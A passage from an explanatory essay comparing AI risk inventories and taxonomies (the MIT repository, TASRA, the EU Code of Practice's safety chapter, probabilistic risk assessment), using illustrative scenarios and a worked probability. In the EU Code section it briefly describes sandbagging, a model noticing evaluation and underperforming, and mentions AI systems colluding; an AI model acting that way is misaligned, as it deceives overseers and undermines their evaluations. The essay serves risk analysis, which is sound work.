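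| Fraud | A gang uses a company's chatbot to defraud pensioners across a country, as planned | 5. Criminal weaponization (disputed) |
| Help with writing malicious code | A gang has a chatbot write software to lock every hospital's files | 5. Criminal weaponization (disputed) |
| Deliberate harm to animals | Poachers use AI to find elephants | Out of scope |
| "Privacy risks" | None, because the entry is only a heading | Not placed |
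| "Damage to political and economic institutions" | None, because the entry names a harm without a cause | Not placed |
| "Governance - Regulation" | None, because the entry is not a risk | Not placed |
| "Dimension - Entity: AI" | None, because the entry is not a risk | Not placed |

The MIT team also had trouble with some of these entries. Slattery and colleagues discarded "Governance - Regulation" because its source never explained how regulation was a risk, and they found the entry about institutions too broad to code. "Dimension - Entity: AI" describes part of a classification scheme, and a copy of its row on PromptRiskDB, a website about AI threats, marks it as excluded. These ten entries are not a random sample, and the team coded most of the database.

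Only the entry on collusion gives almost enough information to determine its leaf. Inventory entries usually name a harm, whereas *TASRA*'s questions are mostly about what a technology's creators expected. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to software for comparing risk lists, links toxic output to the MIT code for unspecified intent, which fits an entry that mentions harm to users but not the developer's plans. The leaf therefore depends on the scenario in the middle column, and a different scenario could move the same entry to another leaf.

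The classification of the privacy leak is open to dispute because lists of AI risks have warned about such leaks for years. An analyst could argue that no large developer can still be surprised by one, which would make the case willful indifference. On that view, publishing an inventory moves cases from one leaf to another even if the software doesn't change. Analysts could settle the dispute by counting a risk as expected only if the developer's own release documents called it substantial.

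In the two entries about gangs, it is unclear who counts as the creator. The company that made the chatbot meant no harm, and if it foresaw substantial misuse, a literal reading of the tree would classify the entries as willful indifference. *TASRA*'s example of criminals who repurpose delivery drones suggests criminal weaponization, but these gangs only typed requests and didn't alter the chatbot. The table counts anyone who directs a system to do harm as one of its creators. This stretches the word "creator", but it keeps gangs and careless companies on separate leaves, which is useful because they call for different remedies.

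### Filling the empty leaves

None of the ten entries falls under "state weaponization" or "bigger than expected". The first leaf is empty only because ten entries are so few. The MIT subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons covers risks that belong there, such as an intelligence agency using AI agents to shut down a neighbouring country's power grid.

As an example of "Bigger than expected," suppose a teacher uses a commercial language model to build a free program that answers messages from the forty families in her class. It keeps all their messages in one shared memory, which seems harmless because the families know one another. A year later, 9,000 schools share the same program and memory, and the program tells parents about the illnesses and custody disputes of children they have never met. The teacher has no staff and doesn't know how many schools have adopted it.

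Under Li and colleagues' safeguard rule, this leak of sensitive information may be a different failure mode from other such leaks, because a limit on the number of users would have prevented the harm but testing the program with forty families would not have. None of the 24 subdomain descriptions published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative mentions a system growing beyond what its maker planned for.

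Even so, the idea is already in the literature. *TASRA* devotes one of its types to it, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. The scenario therefore shows a gap in the MIT headings. The analyst should record the narrower finding, that a shared memory can be safe for one class and dangerous for a country, and search for that separately.

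For such searches, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Risk Navigator is a good place to start because it brings together the literature, incidents and governance documents for each subdomain. The team also keeps a public record of the documents it accepted and rejected. The rejected ones are worth checking because they may include a specialist paper on the problem in question.

An analyst can also move an entry from its current leaf to one where it doesn't seem to belong. For example, the privacy leak placed under diffusion of responsibility could involve three assistants. A clinic's assistant tells any caller which illness the clinic treats on Tuesdays, an employer's assistant confirms that an employee is away every Tuesday, and a taxi firm's assistant mentions the employee's regular booking to the clinic's street. Someone's AI agent questions all three and works out the employee's diagnosis,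 though no single assistant revealed it.

This is not new either, since privacy specialists call it the "mosaic effect". A team that tests one chatbot at a time would still miss it, but after this exercise the team has something to test. Pairing each of the five entries in the table with each of the six leaves gives 30 such combinations, and the table fills five of them.

"Criminal weaponization" is the only leaf with two entries, but it would probably gain many more, since malicious use is one of the seven domains in the MIT Domain Taxonomy. One useful way to split it is by whether the criminal had to alter the system. If so, the company has to act before release, for example by making the model's protections hard to remove; otherwise, it can watch for suspicious accounts.

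The final record should give the version of the inventory, the rules used to settle disputes, and the reason for dismissing each suspected gap. It should also name the events that would prompt another review of the list. In the teacher's case, one such event might be the program reaching 1,000 users.

### Choosing for a purpose

This procedure works even when people dispute where a risk belongs, because the categories serve as prompts in a search for unknown risks, and a scenario is equally useful whichever category prompted it. If categories overlap, the team duplicates an hour of work. The team may do better with two crude trees built on different questions than with one refined tree.

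Incident coding needs categories that different people apply the same way, which rules out most of *TASRA*'s questions. A coder who reads a news story about the school program can see that the program revealed a custody dispute, but not what the teacher expected a year earlier. Questions whose answers appear in the reports, such as whether a person approved the action, work better. Before finalizing its list, a project can have two people code the same 50 reports separately and then rewrite any category on which they often disagree.

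Automatic coding doesn't remove the problem. The AI Incident Database displays machine-generated classifications under an earlier version of the MIT taxonomy. A program can apply a category consistently but with the wrong meaning, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's language model did with "governance failure".

A regulator needs specific duties, each assigned to somebody. *TASRA*'s first type is therefore the hardest for a regulator to use, because no single group is primarily accountable. The law has to assign the duty, as it does when it requires a stock exchange to halt trading after a sudden fall. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, from a survey of experts, include a matrix in which each row is a risk, each column is a type of actor, such as developers or governments, and each cell shows how much responsibility the experts would assign. A regulator could fill the same matrix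 with existing legal duties, and any blank row would be a risk that nobody is legally required to address.

### The EU Code of Practice

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines a fixed list of risks with a search for further ones. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission published the final version of the Code in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

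In the text as of August 2026, a company that signs must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others:

1. It lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using incident reports and other evidence. The examples it must draw on include concentration of power and "non-human welfare", so the elephants might be in scope.
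2. It analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk. The chapter suggests 37 sources, including skill at hacking, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and weak human oversight.
3. It decides which of the risks are "systemic". These must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely.
4. It writes scenarios for every systemic risk it has identified, including the four named ones.

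If the company judges the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again by identifying risks. CSET says the process repeats until all the identified risks are acceptable.

None of the steps is presented as complete. The chapter calls its sources "non-exhaustive", and its glossary defines "including" to mean that the items listed are a minimum. The five types in the first step come closest to an exhaustive set, because "society as a whole" can cover almost any widespread harm. This makes it a catch-all category, and its breadth comes from legal wording rather than evidence about AI.

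The third step can also remove real dangers. A leak that any basic chatbot could cause is not specific to advanced capabilities, so a company may leave it out. This limit on scope is legitimate, but the company applies it to its own product and has an interest in keeping the list short.

The evidence for the lists is the process used to write them. Independent experts led nine months of drafting, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts. The lists therefore probably include the risks those groups already worried about, but this doesn't show whether the process finds any others. The experts who led the work asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for a foresight unit in the EU's AI Office. They complained that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development.

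The open-ended part is also less strict than the fixed list. For the four named risks, a company must define measurable levels of danger based on what its model can do. For a risk the company identifies itself, it can use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. The chapter requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing risks the company has already identified.

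Still, the chapter is a useful second inventory. Its definition of deception includes a model that notices it is being evaluated and underperforms. This is a form of sandbagging, which none of the 24 MIT descriptions mentions. A team that used both lists would have had a reason to consider sandbagging, although the chapter's example involves underperforming on tests, while OpenAI's model underperformed on safety research.

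The chapter also sensibly requires a company to reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think the framework has become inadequate. Such reasons include a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, even a competitor's.

### Deriving hazards from aspects of a system

The Reactor Safety Study applied probabilistic risk assessment to nuclear power. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from four categories of "aspects". Three describe the AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its "affordances", meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act. The fourth, "impact domains", covers the people, institutions and ecosystems the system could harm.

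Assessors use three exercises to get from aspects to hazards. The pharmacy chatbot can illustrate each one:

- Hold everything else fixed and raise one aspect to its highest plausible level. If the chatbot could also place orders, confusing milligrams with micrograms would send out the wrong pills, where before it only gave bad advice.
- Consider harm from success as well as from failure. This leads to the customer who got correct answers and stopped talking to the pharmacist, whom a list of errors would miss.
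- Combine aspects in pairs. A chatbot that knows about drugs and can see past purchases might reveal a pregnancy by recommending vitamins.

The assessors then trace a path from the aspect to the harm and estimate each step, given the ones before it. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that the pharmacy lets the chatbot place orders this year. If it does, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that a confused dose gets into an order, and then a one-in-twenty chance that nobody catches it. The probability of harm is

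1/2 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/4,000.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood instead of exact figures because nobody has good data on unprecedented events. They use a table to combine the band with one of six severity levels, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card shows the highest level found for each group of aspects, not the average. That level can therefore be too low if the worst scenario is left out, though omitting a minor one doesn't affect it. The card also wouldn't show the combined danger of many moderate risks.

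The taxonomy by Wisakanto and colleagues puts a derived structure on top of a compiled inventory. They aim for "comprehensive structural coverage" only in the top three of its five levels, which run from the four categories down to individual aspects. The bottom two levels hold the hazards and are "not meant to be exhaustively pre-defined". Assessors add to them from the MIT Repository, specialist catalogues, and ideas from experts and language models.

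The upper levels have no proof like the one for a tree of yes/no questions, and some harms start outside all three categories that describe the system. For example, a government might launch an attack because it believes that a rival's AI can find its submarines, when the AI lacks the capability, knowledge and access to do so. An assessor who worked forwards from the system's aspects would probably miss this, but one who worked backwards from war, as the method also allows, might think of it.

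The method is also designed to assess one system at a time. Wisakanto and colleagues say researchers still need ways to model failures that several AI systems share. Before starting an assessment, a team could partly make up for this by asking *TASRA*'s first question, which is whether any unified group is responsible.

There is little evidence so far that the taxonomy finds more hazards than other methods. The paper reports that expert reviewers liked how the method breaks down scenarios and records uncertainty, but describes studies of how many hazards it covers as future work. On the project's website, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* promises "more comprehensive hazard discovery" than ad hoc lists provide. When the paper appeared, the spreadsheet that puts the method into practice was an early test version, and the companion paper containing the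 full derivation was still forthcoming.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors decide for themselves when they have examined an aspect enough, though they must write down why. They also acknowledge that the ready-made examples may anchor assessors' thinking, much as the shortened fault trees did in the car experiment. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) found in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* that current approaches across the field often remain theoretical or limited to one domain, without thorough testing in different organizations.

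A direct test would not be hard to arrange. Researchers could pick a system whose failures they know but have not published, and give it to several teams. Some teams would use the aspects, some the MIT list, and some both. The researchers would then count the known failures that each team described precisely enough for someone to choose a safeguard.
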